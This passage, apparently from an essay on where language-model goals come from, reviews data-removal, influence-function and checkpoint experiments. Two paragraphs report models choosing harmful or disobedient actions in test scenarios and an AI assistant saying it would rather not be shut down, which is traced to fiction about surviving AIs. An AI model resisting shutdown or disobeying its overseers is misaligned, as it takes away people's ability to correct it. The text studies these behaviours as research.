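The closest equivalent to raising a squirrel without nuts is to remove possible sources of a behavior from the training data and train the model again. An Othello game can begin with any of four moves, and Li and colleagues trained a model only on games that began with three of them. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the model did equally well on games that began with the fourth, so it can't have been copying remembered games and must have a more general mechanism for choosing legal moves. The experiment didn't test the model's goal or its standard, which were the same as before.

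It is difficult to remove everything relevant from training data written in ordinary language. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald (2024) trained small models on about 100 million words of text from which they had removed an unusual English construction, as in "a beautiful five days". The models still learned to prefer the construction to ungrammatical variants, but they did worse when the researchers also removed related phrases such as "a few days". Similarly, a model trained without any stories in which a machine asks for mercy could still learn to ask for mercy from stories about people.

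Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) applied the method to something closer to goals. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on text containing different amounts of discussion about AI, and tested how often the models chose a harmful or disobedient action in imagined situations. A model trained on ordinary text did so 45% of the time. Adding many documents about well-behaved AI reduced this to 9%. Removing the discussion of AI also lowered the rate, but by much less.

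The models' choices therefore depended partly on what people had written about machines like them. This is direct evidence of borrowing, from an experiment that changed the data but not the architecture or the loss. However, the models still chose some harmful actions after the discussion of AI was removed, and the experiment can't show whether those choices came from other human texts or from something else in training. The test also recorded what the models said they would do, which may differ from what they would pursue over a long task.

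The method may be impossible to apply fully to sentience or purpose in general, because removing every text in which somebody wants, fears or tries to do something would leave very little to learn a language from.

### Tracing behaviour through training

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers also try to estimate which training texts influenced an answer without removing them and retraining. Roger Grosse and colleagues (2023) used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of a given answer would change if the training data contained an extra copy of a passage. They examined an answer in which an AI assistant said it would rather not be shut down. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passages included fiction about an AI that wanted to survive. For a much smaller model, the most influential passages mostly shared words with the answer and had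 little to do with its meaning.

This supports the idea that the wish to survive came from authors, but it doesn't prove it. Influence functions are approximations, and the influence on an answer is usually spread over so many passages that even the top few may have contributed little. Searching for exact matches is easier. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches trillions of words of training text in seconds for phrases that also appear in a model's answer. A match shows that the model could have copied the phrase. If there is no match, the wording is new, but the purpose it expresses may still have come from the training text.

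Saved checkpoints, copies of a network's weights at different stages of training, can show when a mechanism arose, much as Lenski's frozen bacteria can. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. At first it answered the sums in its training data perfectly but new ones badly, so it had only memorised the answers. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, it later acquired a general method, which amounts to moving round a circle, and then lost the parts that had stored individual answers. Someone with only the finished network could have found the circular method, but not that memorising came first.

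Researchers can also restart training from a checkpoint and change what comes next. Stella Biderman and colleagues (2023) released Pythia, a set of 16 language models with 154 checkpoints each, along with the training data in the order the models saw it. They went back to a point 7% before the end of training, changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the remaining text, and resumed training. The new models made fewer stereotyped associations between gender and occupation. Because everything before the checkpoint was identical, the difference must have come from the altered text.

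Replays like those in Avida could also test where a network's goal came from. If the goal appeared with every random seed but disappeared when the rewards changed, the rewards would explain it much better than chance would. To attribute the goal to the network's own interactions, an investigator would also have to keep the reward rule fixed and vary what the network encountered as a result of its actions.

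A finished network also contains some evidence of its training. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained copies of a language model on mathematics problems, calculating the loss from every word for some copies and from a single random word for others. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart from their internal activity, which Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers could not use. It still separated the two kinds when tested on new copies trained on a different set of problems. But the classifier detected only roughly how often a network received feedback, not what the feedback rewarded.

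Pythia's developers published their training data and checkpoints, but most companies keep theirs private. An outsider who wants to know why a commercial chatbot pursues some end must therefore rely largely on its behavior, as a biologist watching a squirrel does, although the company may have the records the outsider lacks.
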